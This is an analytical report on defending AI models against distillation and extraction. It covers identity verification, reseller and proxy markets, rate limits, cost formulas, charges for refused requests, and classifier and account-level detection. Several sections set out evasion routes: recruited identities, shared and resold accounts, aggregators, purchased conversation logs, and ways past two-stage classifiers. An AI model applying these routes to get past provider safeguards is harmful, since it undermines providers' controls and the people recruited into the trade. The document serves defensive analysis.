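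## Whether identity checks alone can stop extraction

The claim to test is that extraction at a useful scale would stop if a provider verified the customer behind every account. Anthropic doesn't make this claim. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman presents identity verification as one of a range of detection systems, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. The claim is still worth testing because the cases where it fails show which other defences a provider needs.

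"Useful scale" is an important part of the claim. Identity checks don't have to stop every stray conversation. They have to keep an extractor below the amount of data that improves a student model, which may be a thousand good examples for a narrow skill and hundreds of thousands or more for a broad one. For that to happen, all of the following would have to be true:

- Each verified person or company has one account and really controls it.
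- Customers don't share or resell their access.
- Nobody reaches the model through an intermediary that skips the checks.
- Customers use the answers on their own behalf and for the purpose they declared.
- Nobody sells the answers to a lab afterwards.

An extractor needs only one of these to fail, as long as the gap is wide enough to carry the volume.

### Accounts in other people's names

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the supply chain behind the transfer stations. Some merchants open accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards. Few businesses handle more than one or two steps, so a provider that shuts down one operator leaves the rest intact. Document and selfie checks have created work for suppliers who use AI to forge documents and faces, and for others who recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America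 to complete the check in person.

A recruited person is the harder problem. The document is genuine and the live face matches it, so better forgery detection doesn't help. Qian bases the account of recruiting on informal conversations and desk research, which are reasonable evidence that the practice exists but don't show how common it is.

Qian also gives no price for a Claude account that has already passed Anthropic's check. The nearest precedent in the article is Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to confirm that each user is a different person. Black-market sellers offered iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, which covers websites that sell accounts, describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that delivers TikTok accounts automatically at all hours and lists those that have already passed real-name verification as a separate product. Another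 shop advertises Google Ads agency accounts as more trusted than ordinary ones and prices them between £5 and €300.

The advertised prices are in the tens or hundreds of dollars, although an advertisement doesn't prove that the account works, and none of these services uses quite the same check as Anthropic. If verified accounts for AI models cost about the same, identity checks would make an account cost much more than a disposable email address, but a company could still afford it.

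OpenAI lets each person verify only once, which makes willing recruits scarcer, but the same person could still verify an account with another provider.

### Resold access

A reseller can also divide an account that a real customer opened in their own name. Qian describes operators who split a $200 monthly Claude subscription among several users by giving each an hourly quota, and others who buy customers' unused allowance. Resellers also use corporate and educational discounts. Together, these methods bring the price in China down to 10% to 30% of the official price.

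The same trade exists on underground forums elsewhere. Researchers at the identity-security company Okta examined a service called Poison Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access While Its Operator Sees Every Customer* (2026). The service charges 5 to 15% of the official price, and its operator says it draws on free credits, such as the $100 available to new accounts on Amazon's cloud. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service, Ecomagent, had nearly 970 users.

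Those are small businesses, but some resellers in China are much larger. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the top reseller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another service, CloseAI, includes a "ban cost" in its ordinary operating expenses to cover the accounts it expects providers to close.

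Identity checks would hurt the part of this trade that collects free credits. Collecting them is worthwhile only if one operator can open many accounts cheaply, which a strict limit of one account per person would prevent. Checks would do less about shared subscriptions, where the subscriber is a real person who passed the check honestly. The sharing starts after the check, so a provider can discover it only by watching how people use the account.

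### Cloud platforms and aggregators

A customer who uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, sends requests to Amazon. As CNAS points out, Amazon promises not to share those inputs and outputs with the models' developers, so Anthropic may know little or nothing about that customer. Aggregators such as OpenRouter may hold the only record that links a request to a person, and they may split one customer's traffic among several hosts, none of which sees the full volume. OpenRouter has a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the customer decides whether to turn it on.

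In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI said that Chinese companies used third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers to get around its controls, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that extractors switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. If a developer checked identities only on its own website, extractors would probably move to whichever platform had the weakest identity checks.

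This gap is easier to close than the others because cloud platforms and commercial aggregators are registered companies that want to keep selling the models. Amazon's promise about prompts doesn't prevent it from asking customers for a passport. Identity checks at these companies would not cover open-source routing software such as LiteLLM, which an extractor can run on its own machines. That software doesn't hide anyone's identity by itself, but it spreads requests across accounts, and no outside company keeps a record of who sent them.

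### Verified companies with customers of their own

In September 2025, Anthropic banned any business that Chinese companies own more than half of, directly or indirectly, according to Qian. Knowing exactly who owns each customer would still leave a gap, because a company with no Chinese shareholders may have a Chinese client.

The trade in training data shows that such an arrangement can be ordinary. American vendors build practice tasks and expert demonstrations for AI labs. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) cites reporting that the six leading Chinese labs together spend over $500 million a year with these vendors. Dagher also says that vendors now use frontier models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts.

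Dagher says that virtually no laws govern the vendors' dealings with Chinese labs, and does not accuse the vendors of passing on model outputs without permission. But a data vendor that did so would pass any identity check, because it is the company it claims to be. The check would identify the vendor but not the lab that trained on the outputs.

### Conversations bought second-hand

Labs can also buy saved conversations instead of opening accounts. Every request that passes through a transfer station can leave a full copy on the operator's server, including the prompt, the answer and any use of software tools. Several Chinese developers have said that operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from these logs.

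In May 2026, Qian considered the systematic sale of the logs unverified. Qian's article cited several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that gave no clear source for the text. Anthropic has since alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, although nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives such purchases as the main reason that stopping distillation entirely may be difficult, since the people who had the conversations were legitimate users. Identity checks would correctly verify these users without preventing the sale of their transcripts.

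Second-hand logs are flawed as training data because the buyer can't choose the prompts or be sure which model wrote the answers. A lab that trains on them may copy a weaker model than the one it paid for. Qian describes an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, who found that many of the proxies substituted cheaper models for the ones they advertised. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, while Google's own API scored about 84%.

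Logs from coding agents contain real engineering problems, often with a solution that the user has checked. A lab would otherwise have to pay experts for such material. The logs are probably a good source of varied examples of professional work, but a poor way to copy one chosen ability.

### Extraction after the checks began

In February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most, and in April it introduced document and selfie checks. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba followed, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or 640,000 a day, according to Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers, cited by Uren. Anthropic's later count of 151 million exchanges for May to July averages about 1.6 million a day. The two periods overlap, so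 the totals can't be added, but neither suggests that extraction slowed.

This is good evidence that selective checks don't stop extraction, but much weaker evidence about universal checks. Anthropic asked only some users for documents, and Qian could still use Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering the check. Some of Alibaba's accounts may have been opened before the checks began. Anthropic also hasn't said how many of the 25,000 accounts passed an identity check, failed one or never faced one. That breakdown would be more useful for judging the value of KYC than any total published so far.

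### What checks add to an extractor's costs

A simple formula shows what universal checks might achieve against a buyer who can find people to pass them:

$$\text{total cost} = N \times p + \frac{N}{q} \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of exchanges the extractor needs, $p$ is the price of each exchange, $q$ is the number of exchanges the extractor gets from an account before the provider bans it, and $c$ is the cost of each account. The extractor therefore needs $N/q$ accounts. Identity checks mostly raise $c$.

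Anthropic's February totals give a rough value for $q$. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of 667 per account. That average covers three very different campaigns, and it may be too low if some accounts were still working when Anthropic counted them. With $q = 667$, an extractor who wants a million exchanges needs about 1,500 accounts.

If an account cost $1 when a disposable email address was enough and $50 when it needed a real person with a document, the extractor's bill for accounts would rise from $1,500 to $75,000. The table adds a third case at $300 per account, near the top of the range for Google Ads agency accounts, and uses a price of 10 cents per exchange. All the dollar values are assumptions.

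| Assumed cost of one account | Cost of 1,500 accounts | Total for a million exchanges at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,500 | $101,500 |
| $50 | $75,000 | $175,000 |
| $300 | $450,000 | $550,000 |

The figure of 10 cents per exchange is a guess, but probably the right order of magnitude. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 10 cents works out to between $4 and $11 per million tokens.

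Account costs are fifty times higher in the second row than in the first, but the total is only 72% higher. Dagher cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a realistic imitation of an office chat system, in which AI agents can practise, costs around $300,000. The extra $73,500 for verified accounts is about a quarter of that. It might put off a university group, but a company like Alibaba would hardly notice it. Even the 25,000 accounts of the spring campaign would cost only $1.25 million at $50 each.

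The formula assumes that accounts are always available at price $c$, which may not hold at that scale. If the provider strictly enforced a limit of one account per person, the extractor would have to recruit 25,000 people, replace those whose accounts the provider closed, and keep the whole effort secret. The extractor could run out of recruits long before running out of money. I think this is the best reason to believe that universal checks might do more than the table suggests.

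The change would affect resellers sooner than the labs. A $50 account that lasts for 667 exchanges adds about 7.5 cents to the cost of each one. A reseller that charges a tenth of an assumed official price of 10 cents takes in only one cent per exchange, so it would have to raise its prices several times over or get far more use out of each account. Higher prices would drive away some of the ordinary customers whose traffic now hides the extraction, but many would stay because they can't buy directly from Anthropic.

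### What a verified account gives the provider

Qian says the suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban. Under universal verification they would also need another person, or at least a document and face the provider had not seen before. So a provider that already bans many accounts benefits more from KYC than one that rarely does, since each ban takes away a verified account that the extractor paid for.

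Verification also gives investigators more to compare. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods. With verified accounts, it could also look for a document, face or company registration number that appears on more than one account. An extractor can avoid these matches by never reusing these details, but that takes discipline and makes the operation more expensive.

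A ban tied to a passport lasts longer than one tied to an email address, but it falls on the person who showed the passport, who may have done so once for a small payment and may know nothing about AI. Qian warns that sellers can reuse the same faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the people pictured in legal trouble. A provider that relies on lasting bans will punish some of the people this trade exploits, while the lab that hired them looks for others.

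Checks on companies produce better evidence than checks on individuals. If a named business has declared its purpose and accepted terms that forbid distillation, the provider can pursue that business for a breach, whereas checking a recruited stranger gives the provider only a name.

### The case for checking organisations and resellers

These differences suggest a stricter kind of KYC that would check fewer customers more thoroughly. Dagher proposes a version for companies that sell training data. Before a sale, the vendor would have to establish who owns the customer and what the data will be used to train, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. Dagher thinks this is workable because each vendor has only a handful of well-known customers, but accepts that such rules are hard to enforce for an AI company that serves millions.

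But an AI company doesn't have millions of resellers. It could let hobbyists skip the selfie check and instead demand ownership and end-use information from the businesses best able to hide an extractor: cloud platforms, aggregators and large business customers. It could also require the intermediaries to identify their own users. An aggregator that refused would lose access to the models. CNAS notes that aggregators depend on that access, which gives them a reason to cooperate. CNAS also wants closer scrutiny of any new intermediary that shares infrastructure, staff, payment channels or routing patterns with one the US government has already blacklisted.

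I find this more convincing than requiring a selfie from every user. It would close much of the gap at cloud platforms and aggregators, and it would make a shell company riskier to run because somebody would have to lie in writing about who owns it.

If a provider asked only its large customers for ownership records, it would miss most accounts in a campaign made up of small ones. The 28.8 million exchanges in the spring came to about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A developer can use that many on a single coding task. A lower threshold would catch more of these accounts, but it would also bring back the burden on ordinary developers that selective checks are meant to avoid.

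Transfer stations would be just as hard to reach. They have no reseller's contract to lose, because each of their accounts looks to the provider like an ordinary customer's. CloseAI operates openly, claiming Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and calling itself Asia's largest enterprise AI transfer platform, but it only has to hide its connection to each account from the provider. Contracts could forbid authorised resellers to sell their customers' conversations, but the provider cannot see whether a copy has left a reseller's server.

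Dagher responds to such leaks by arguing that higher costs are better than no costs, and that smuggling is no reason to start exporting the best chips. This is a good argument for stricter checks, but it does not show that checks alone can stop useful extraction. Uren expects the resale market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, because so many ordinary customers finance it. CNAS lists identity screening among the defences that companies already use and judges them insufficient as a whole. The NSA, CISA and FBI do not include identity verification among their three recommended immediate actions, which are detecting suspicious activity, altering the answers sent to suspected extractors, and sharing intelligence between companies.

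On this evidence, I don't think identity checks alone can stop extraction, even if organisations are checked strictly. Purchased logs would be enough to defeat the checks if the trade is as large as Chinese developers suggest, and even without purchased logs, recruited identities make it doubtful that the checks would suffice. A provider that has already made accounts expensive can still reduce how much each one yields. In the cost formula, halving $q$ raises an extractor's bill as much as doubling $c$, and it doesn't require customers to prove their identity.

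## Rate limits, quotas and charges

A provider can reduce what an extractor gets from each account by limiting its usage. API companies already do this to stop a few heavy customers from slowing the service for everyone else. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives both misuse and capacity as reasons for the limits on Claude.

### What the limits allow

Anthropic limits the requests, input tokens and output tokens that an organisation can use per minute. The allowance refills at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum, so a customer can't save up unused allowance overnight. If it runs out, the API returns an error until enough has been restored. A separate "ramp limit" lets a customer exceed its recent peak usage by only a fixed amount each minute.

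Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500 on its Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. New organisations may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as the organisation builds up a history of use. Customers can request higher limits once they use half of their current ones. Starting low makes sense because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse on new accounts, according to its *Preserved thinking*. But a history of use is weak evidence of honesty, because a proxy network's ordinary customers give its accounts a normal-looking history with no extra effort from the network.

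The spending cap restricts a single account much more than the per-minute limits do. A Start customer may send Claude Opus 5 up to 1,000 requests a minute, or a million in under 17 hours. The token limits would slow this down, but even at 25,000 output tokens per exchange, the account could complete 16 exchanges a minute, or 23,000 a day. At 10 cents per exchange, the price assumed earlier for the cost formula, the account would reach its $500 cap after 5,000 exchanges. A Scale customer could buy two million a month.

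To spare honest customers, a provider can set its caps from records of what they use. Let $X$ be the number of requests that a legitimate account sends in a day. The provider decides what share $\alpha$ of those accounts it is willing to inconvenience, and picks the smallest cap $C$ for which

$$P(X > C) \le \alpha.$$

With a million legitimate accounts and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, up to a thousand customers would hit the cap on a typical day. Most people send a handful of requests, while a company that runs a product on the API may send hundreds of thousands. A cap that suits the company would be far too loose for everyone else. Tiers let the provider apply the rule separately to new accounts, hobbyists and large businesses. Anthropic says it tries to minimise the effect of its limits on common usage patterns, but it hasn't published the usage figures behind them.

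### Requests per account in the known campaigns

The table shows each reported volume divided by the reported number of accounts. The first row comes from Anthropic's February disclosure and the second from its letter to US lawmakers, as Uren reports it. Tom's Hardware gives the figures for Moonshot's relayed requests and for the spike that OpenAI disclosed. The last row comes from Anthropic's September report.

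| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, February 2026 disclosure | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 667 | period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 5.6 |
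| OpenAI's spike, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | at most 4 | at most 2 |
| Alibaba at its summer peak, one day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | at most 860 | at most 860 |

A developer using a coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day. A cap of 500 a day would inconvenience few developers, but it would be almost a hundred times the average in Moonshot's relay. A cap low enough to restrict that relay, say five a day, would make Claude useless for programming.

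The exception is Alibaba's peak day, when a cap of 500 would have cut volume by about 40%. Alibaba could have made up the difference by using 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500, and one of its pools alone had almost 5,000 accounts.

Averages can also hide heavy accounts. In its February disclosure, Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even if there were 999 accounts, each would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges, five times the average for the three labs together. Suppose that 90% of the 24,000 accounts had sent only 100 exchanges each. The remaining 2,400 would have sent almost 5,800 each, and a total allowance of 1,000 per account would have cut the overall number from 16 million to under 5 million. If every account had sent 667, the same allowance would have blocked none of them. A provider can check the actual distribution in its own logs,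 but outsiders have only the averages.

An account may also have sent well over the daily average of 5.6 requests on the days when it was active, because some of Moonshot's accounts may have worked for one day before Anthropic banned them and others for all ten.

### How long a million exchanges takes

If an extractor needs $N$ exchanges and has $A$ working accounts, each with a daily cap of $c$, the collection takes at least

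$$T = \frac{N}{A \times c} \text{ days.}$$

For a million exchanges, that gives:

| Daily cap per account | 100 accounts | 1,000 accounts | 5,000 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 days | 100 days | 20 days | 5 days |
| 100 | 100 days | 10 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 1 day | 5 hours | about 1 hour |

The proxy network that Anthropic described in February had more than 20,000 accounts. Even if each account were limited to ten exchanges a day, a cap honest developers would find intolerable, such a network could collect a million exchanges in five days if it used all its capacity for extraction. A group with only 100 accounts would need 1,000 days under the same cap, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

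Caps are more useful when the provider also bans accounts quickly. Anthropic says it sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of an operation, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. An account limited only to 1,000 requests a minute could send 120,000 in that time. With a daily cap of 100, the extractor would get at most 100 before losing the account. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so an extractor has to keep replacing accounts to maintain $A$ in the formula.

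### Capping linked accounts together

If a provider can link several accounts, for example through shared payment details, it can give them a shared quota. Opening more linked accounts then doesn't let the extractor make more requests. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts relayed about 30,000 requests a day, enough to reach a million in 33 days. Under a shared cap of 1,000 requests a day, reaching a million would take almost three years.

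That assumes the provider finds every account. If it linked 90% of them, the joint cap would not cover the other 538. At their old average they would add only about 3,000 requests a day, but the operator could use them more heavily. With an individual cap of 100 a day, they could send 53,800, more than the whole network sent before. A joint cap therefore needs either nearly complete linking or a fairly tight individual cap as well. Heavier use does make the accounts easier to notice, since one that sends 100 requests a day stands out more than one that sends six.

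If the provider is sure that the accounts belong to an extractor, it should ban them. If it is unsure, a joint cap is better, because a university department or a small agency may also share a payment card and a network address, and a cap would slow its work without cutting it off. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists both usage caps and bans among Anthropic's measures against persistent abusers.

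From about 2 November 2026, OpenAI apparently limited how many paid ChatGPT accounts could share a device or payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese press report on account closures. Six days later, users complained of a wave of bans, and some said they had never shared or resold access. OpenAI had not commented, so any link between the bans and the limit is speculation. Extractors who use virtual cards, as Alibaba did, can get around a per-card limit more easily than a family that shares one card.

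### Limits on particular kinds of request

Some requests give an extractor more information than others. A request for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, reveals both the most likely token and how much less likely the second one was. The 2024 attack on the last layer of two OpenAI models relied on log-probabilities.

Withholding scores mainly hurts extractors who lack good prompts of their own. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks on small image classifiers. An attacker with no real images needed the scores and 2 million to 20 million queries, while one with suitable images needed only the labels and fewer than 10,000 queries. A lab with a stock of real coding problems is more like the second attacker.

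An extractor can partly make up for missing probabilities by sending the same prompt $k$ times and counting how often an answer appears. If the answer's true probability is $p$, this estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$. For $p = 0.5$, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 2,500 requests. A more practical use of repeated prompts is to ask for eight solutions to a hard problem and keep the best one. A provider can limit identical prompts within an account, but it would have to compare prompts across accounts to stop an extractor from spreading them out. Honest developers also repeat prompts to test a product's reliability.

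In a batch job, the customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later, which suits an extractor because it doesn't need immediate replies. Anthropic allows 100,000 requests per batch and lets a Start customer keep 200,000 in the queue, with no ramp limit. Five such customers could together queue a million requests if their spending caps allowed it. A provider could reserve large batches for organisations whose identity it has checked, which would affect few hobbyists.

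### Making queries more expensive

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed requiring proof of work, in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before receiving each answer. The puzzle is to find a suffix that, when added to a given string, makes a hash function's output start with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the provider can check the solution with a single hash.

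The puzzles get harder as a customer learns more about the model than an ordinary customer would. To measure this, the provider trains up to 250 "teacher" models on its own data and has them vote on each query. An answer reveals more when the vote is split. The provider adds up how much each customer's answers have revealed and compares the total with what it expects from normal use after the same number of queries.

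In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the puzzles increased the time for 9,000 ordinary queries from 148 seconds to 182. An attacker using photographs from a different set needed almost 24,000 seconds, over 160 times as long as without the puzzles. But an attacker with photographs of the right kind needed only 163 seconds instead of 132, and made the most accurate copy, at 91.7%. The puzzles added little delay for this attacker because its queries looked like ordinary use. Moonshot's relayed requests would pose the same problem, since real customers wrote them.

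Splitting queries between accounts would also lower each account's running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested basing the charge on each individual query instead, but left testing this to future work. Later that year, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) found the scheme hard to apply to encoders, models that turn an image into a list of numbers rather than a label. The teachers therefore have no labels to vote on, and the training data is so varied that normal use is hard to define. Both problems seem worse for a general-purpose language model.

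Even the heavy penalty in the CIFAR-10 test takes under seven hours of computing on one processor, and renting a processor for that long costs less than a dollar. A company that sells access can raise an extractor's costs more directly by charging money. Raising the price of every request would hurt all customers, so Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks.

Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests on 24 September 2026, according to KultureGeek. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers pay for a request that a classifier blocks before Claude has written anything if it was blocked for biological harm, help with developing a competing AI model, or an attempt to make Claude reproduce its reasoning. Requests blocked at that stage for cyber risks or general harms are free. All blocked requests count against the customer's rate limits.

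The effect on an extractor depends on how often the classifier works. If a share $s$ of attempts gets through, a successful exchange costs $a$ and a blocked one costs $b$, then each success costs on average

$$a + \frac{1-s}{s} \times b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 10 cents and $b$ is 2 cents. If half the attempts succeed, the charge raises the cost of each success to only 12 cents. If 1% succeed, the extractor pays for 99 failures per success, and the cost rises to $2.08. A million successful exchanges would then cost about $2 million instead of $100,000.

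The charge does much less to discourage early experiments. If each of the unnamed lab's twelve thousand test prompts had about 400 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the lab would have paid roughly $50 if every prompt had been blocked. An extractor who asks for ordinary code may never be blocked, and one who uses a stolen card doesn't pay the charge.

### When the wrong customer pays

Customers also pay when they are wrongly blocked, which is the obvious objection to these charges. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work and beneficial biology can trigger the categories it charges for. A Google customer made a similar complaint in *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a thread on the company's developer forum, objecting to paying for refusals that had been free with the previous model.

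Anthropic replies that it charges only where it measures few false positives. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's own figure for its distillation safeguards, a false positive rate below 0.1%. At 2 cents per blocked request, a million legitimate requests would lead to less than $20 in wrongful charges, which is trivial for customers as a whole.

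The errors won't be spread evenly across users, though. Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in a program's output as a common trigger for blocking. A developer whose software asks for that field in every answer could have one request after another blocked, and pay for each until they changed the prompt. Anthropic may not count these blocks as false positives, because the software does ask for the model's reasoning.

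A provider could waive the charge for each account's first few blocked requests, but an extractor with thousands of accounts would get that allowance on every one. An allowance of five per account would have covered the average user in OpenAI's July spike. Refunds after a review would be harder to exploit, because an honest developer could explain one faulty prompt, while the operator of a proxy network would have to defend thousands of accounts.

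## Detecting extraction from requests and from linked accounts

Joint caps and charges for blocked requests work only if the provider can recognise extraction. The provider can look for it in a single request, in everything one account sends over days or weeks, or in the behaviour of a group of accounts.

A single request isn't enough to detect extraction, as Anthropic's example of a data-analyst prompt shows. Only the prompt's demand for "complete and transparent reasoning" would especially interest an extractor, and an auditor checking the result would want the same thing. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of a distillation attack as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. Volume and repetition can be detected only by looking at many requests together.

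| What the provider examines | Signs of extraction | Honest use that looks similar | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | attempts to draw out hidden reasoning | software that asks for a "reasoning" field in every answer | block the request |
| One account over time | repeated templates, narrow topics | automated tests of a product | limit use, ask for identification or an explanation |
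| A group of accounts | shared payment methods, synchronised timing, one template across many accounts | a university department or an agency | joint cap if in doubt, ban if sure |

### Classifiers for single requests

Anthropic's extraction classifiers look for requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. A direct request tells the model to write out its hidden thoughts. An indirect one might resemble the instruction Google found in 100,000 Gemini prompts, which concerned only the language of the model's thinking.

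Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI uses both input and output classifiers. An input classifier reads the request, so it can stop an attempt before the model uses any computing time on an answer. An output classifier reads what the model writes, so it can recognise a reasoning trace even if the request was well disguised. But APIs often stream an answer to the customer while the model is still writing it, so part of the trace could arrive before the classifier has read enough to recognise it. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks to hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware.

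A classifier can also read the request and the answer together. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes testing this design against harmful content, not extraction. The combined classifier cut successful attempts to get past the safeguards by more than half, but it increased compute use by 50%. Anthropic reduced the compute needed by using two classifiers in sequence. The first uses less compute and screens every exchange, then passes only the suspicious ones to the second. The first can produce more false positives because a flagged request gets a second check instead of a refusal.

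Anthropic's extraction safeguard also has two stages, according to The Tribune, and probably works in much the same way. Some assumed numbers show how the stages combine. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of extraction requests and 5% of legitimate ones, and the second confirms 95% of the extraction requests it receives and 2% of the legitimate ones. Together they catch

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90\%$$

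of the extraction requests and wrongly block

$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1\%$$

of the legitimate ones. The expensive classifier reads only about one request in twenty. The weakness is that it never sees what the first stage lets through, so an extractor only has to fool the cheaper of the two.

Anthropic and OpenAI both compare these defences with the ones they use for more obviously dangerous requests. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic describing its system as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes its updated safeguards as closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. The comparison is reasonable for attempts to extract reasoning, because a classifier can learn to recognise those requests, much as it can learn to recognise questions about pathogens. It is much less reasonable when an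 extractor collects ordinary answers to coding problems, since those requests may be identical to a customer's.

KultureGeek reports that internal and external teams attacked Anthropic's classifiers and that the company fixed the bypasses they found. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a fall of around 90 to 99% in harvested data, but this is the combined effect of several measures and doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed.

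### What a false positive rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic's false positive rate of below 0.1% is, in the standard definition, a share of legitimate cases:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate cases wrongly flagged}}{\text{all legitimate cases}}.$$

People easily mistake this figure for the share of flags that are wrong, which can be far higher. The Straits Times applies it to Anthropic's safety system as a whole, while The Tribune applies it to the classifier. Since the classifier judges requests, the figure most likely means that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. Neither newspaper reports what traffic Anthropic used to measure this, and the rate for all customers' requests may be very different from the rate for developers whose work resembles extraction.

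How many flags are right depends on how common extraction is. Assume that a provider receives 10 million legitimate requests and 10,000 extraction requests, and that its classifier catches 90% of the extraction with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It then flags 9,000 extraction requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. The share of correct flags is

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 47\%,$$

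so fewer than half of the flags are right, even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9% of legitimate requests. The table repeats the calculation with less and more extraction. All its figures follow from the same assumed error rates.

| Extraction requests among 10 million legitimate ones | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
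| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

During a campaign as large as Alibaba's, the last row may be the most accurate. But if the defences work and extractors give up, the provider's situation moves towards the first row, and most of the remaining flags fall on honest customers. A provider that tuned its responses during a large campaign would need to revisit them afterwards.

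Whether a doubtful flag justifies a response depends on the harm of a mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a flag is right, $B$ the benefit of acting against a real extractor, and $C$ the harm of acting against an honest customer. Acting is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

An honest customer whose request is wrongly blocked may lose only a minute rewording it. If a wrongful block does half as much harm as a correct block does good, the provider should block whenever $p$ is above 33%, so the 47% in the example is enough. A wrongful ban can shut down a customer's product. If it does ten times as much harm as a correct ban does good, $p$ has to exceed 91%, and a single flag is far from enough.

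### Patterns within one account

A provider can be more certain that an account is extracting its model if it waits to see whether the account collects more flags. Suppose an honest account sends 1,000 requests in a month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The account has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so reviewing every account with a single flag would bother most heavy users. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. An extractor that sent 1,000 recognisable requests would collect about 900 flags, so a threshold of ten would separate extractors from honest accounts almost perfectly.

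Real errors aren't independent, though. A program that asks for a "reasoning" field in each answer could reach the threshold of ten within a minute. Extractors can also keep their requests below the threshold by spreading them across many accounts. In OpenAI's July spike, users averaged at most four requests each.

Other signals come from comparing an account's requests with each other. To find repeated templates, a provider can split each prompt into overlapping runs of three words and calculate the share of runs that two prompts have in common:

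$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of runs. Two 20-word prompts that differ by one word in the middle have 18 runs each and share 15, so their score is $15/21$, or about 0.71. Unrelated prompts score close to zero. This standard technique would detect small variations on the data-analyst prompt, or the fixed text that Alibaba's software added to every request. It fails if the extractor has a model rewrite each prompt from scratch. The provider can then compare meanings instead of words, but honest customers with similar tasks will also match.

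Anthropic calls its own tools for recognising patterns of extraction in API traffic "behavioral fingerprinting". It hasn't listed the features they use, perhaps because extractors could use the list to avoid detection. Obvious candidates are an account's mix of topics, the pace of its requests and how the customer responds to answers. A person often asks a follow-up question or complains about a mistake, whereas a program that collects training data may move straight on to the next prompt.

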